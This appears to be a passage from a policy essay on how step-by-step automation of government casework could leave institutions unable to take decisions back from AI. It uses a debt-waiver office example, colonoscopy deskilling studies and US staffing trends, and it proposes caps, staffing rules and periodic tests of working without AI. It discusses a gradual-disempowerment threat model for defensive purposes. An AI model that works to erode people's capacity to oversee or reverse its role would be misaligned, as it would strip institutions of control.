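Suppose officials decide all 40,000 debt-waiver applications at first. Parliament has authorised automation, and at each yearly renewal the director gives AI a fifth of the cases that officials still decide. After ten renewals, officials decide about 11% of the cases (0.8^10).

| Renewals | Cases people still decide | Officials needed at 24 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 10 |
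| 3 | 20,480 | 5.1 |
| 5 | about 13,100 | 3.3 |
| 10 | about 4,300 | 1.1 |

The first renewal moves 8,000 cases and the tenth moves fewer than 1,100, so each change looks more modest than the last. Every director could truthfully report that she had kept four-fifths of the human role she inherited. She might also have tested each change, published the policy, kept an exception route and given proper reasons. A court would have no obvious ground for stopping the tenth renewal that it didn't have for the first.

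Stricter rules might only slow this down. If they halved the share that moves each year, to a tenth, the office would reach the same point after about 21 years instead of ten. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, reports a similar pattern from a computer simulation. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern fell to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With ways to contest decisions and minimum levels of attention to important problems, it took 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't a forecast. Sahoo assumes that institutions keep treating human deliberation as an inefficiency to remove, which Jedlička disputes.

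A delay can still be very valuable, because ten or fifteen more years would give people time to develop better institutions or to find out that the fear was mistaken. The 4,300 remaining cases might be the ones where human judgment matters most, and the other applicants might be getting faster and more accurate decisions. The arrangement becomes dangerous if the office can no longer go back to making those decisions itself.

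### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of how doctors performed without such a system after they had begun using one routinely. The share of unassisted procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

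The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain some of the difference. Sánchez classifies such findings as a signal that needs further testing, and says the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A later Norwegian trial didn't find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it, but once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the first and last rates were almost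 the same. Neither group appears to have lost or gained skill.

Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. There is also some evidence that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better in their own colonoscopies.

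All of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, with AI pointing out possible polyps. An official whose cases have gone to a model stops deciding them altogether, so she might lose more skill than the doctors did. Or she might lose less, because the ability to judge hardship may fade more slowly without practice than the ability to spot a small polyp. We can't tell from these studies which is more likely.

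Keeping people involved doesn't guarantee that they improve decisions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. In that trial, a rule making the doctor's answer final would have led to a lower score than using GPT-4's answer, which supports Davidson's warning about refusing to hand decisions over.

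An institution can lose a skill even if none of its employees do, by not replacing those who leave. Sahoo thinks that an organisation that keeps moving its experts to urgent work will eventually be able to do only urgent work, and that rebuilding the expertise would then cost more than anyone was willing to spend.

The debt-waiver office shows why the last few officials matter. Suppose an experienced official can train two recruits a year, each of whom can do the same the following year. An office with three officials would have nine after a year, enough for 36,000 applications. An office with one official would need two years to reach nine. An office with none would have to find someone elsewhere who knew the work, and there might be no one if every similar office had automated at the same time.

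#### More AI and fewer officials in the United States

The US government is adopting AI and cutting staff at the same time. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. In February 2025 the president ordered agencies to prepare large staff cuts, and in April the White House budget office told them to accelerate their use of AI. A 2026 rule made it easier to dismiss career officials in policy roles. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

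Together, these figures weaken the argument that officials will keep government steerable, because there are fewer people to take decisions back from AI and those who remain have more to lose by objecting. The figures don't show how many decisions have moved to AI, since the inventory would count a tool that transcribes meetings and a tool that helps decide thousands of claims as one use each. They also don't show that AI has replaced the people who left.

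### Limits on the total

The existing rules don't add transfers together, so a legislature that wanted to prevent the ten-year slide would have to write one that does. Sahoo proposes requiring people to deliberate on some high-impact choices, and using a supermajority rule to protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term. He is willing to waste resources this way because he thinks people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practise it. An office like the debt-waiver office would need more specific limits.

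The simplest rule is a cap on the share of cases that AI may decide. If people had to decide at least a quarter of applications, or 10,000 a year, the cap would stop the director at the seventh renewal, which would otherwise leave people about 8,400. The office would need two and a half officials to decide the 10,000. A director could comply by giving people the easiest cases, so the law should require people to decide the gravest cases and a random selection of others.

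A cap could harm some applicants. If officials get 10% of cases wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, giving officials 10,000 cases a year causes 500 extra errors. The office could avoid this by having an official and the model decide the same cases separately and sending disagreements to a senior official. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree in about 1,400 cases and both be wrong in only 50. A senior official who got a tenth of the disagreements wrong would add 140 errors, for a total of 190, compared with 500 if the model decided alone. Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but the cases officials decide to stay in practice could also make the results more accurate.

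A staffing rule would protect the ability to recover more directly than a cap does. The law could require the office to keep three experienced officials who decide real cases every week, however good the model becomes. Their budget would also need protection, because officials who duplicate a machine's work are an obvious target for cuts.

The office should also decide cases without AI for a fixed period to test whether it still can. It receives about 770 applications in an average week. Ten officials could just about decide them all, but one official could decide only 77. A director who had promised that her staff could take over would have to explain why the other 693 were left undecided. To avoid harming anyone, the office could suspend recovery of the debts until it had caught up.

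The director's yearly renewal concerns only the next fifth. If the legal authority for all the office's automation expired every five years, Parliament would have to vote on the whole change, from 40,000 human decisions to 13,100. But if the office had no staff to fall back on, Parliament couldn't refuse renewal without stopping the service, so compulsory expiry also needs the staffing rule.

Someone would have to track the use of AI across government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI participates in legal processes and policymaking, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. An inventory like the American one could list how many final decisions each system makes, how many people could still make them, and how the office performed in its last week without AI. Sales's expert commission would be a natural choice to publish those numbers, if it could check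 some of them itself.

Applying such limits to companies would be harder. A legislature could require hospitals, banks and power companies to prove that they can run essential services for a week without their AI systems, but it could impose the cost only on domestic companies, not on their competitors abroad. Governments would have to agree on common limits, and each would gain if the others complied and it didn't.
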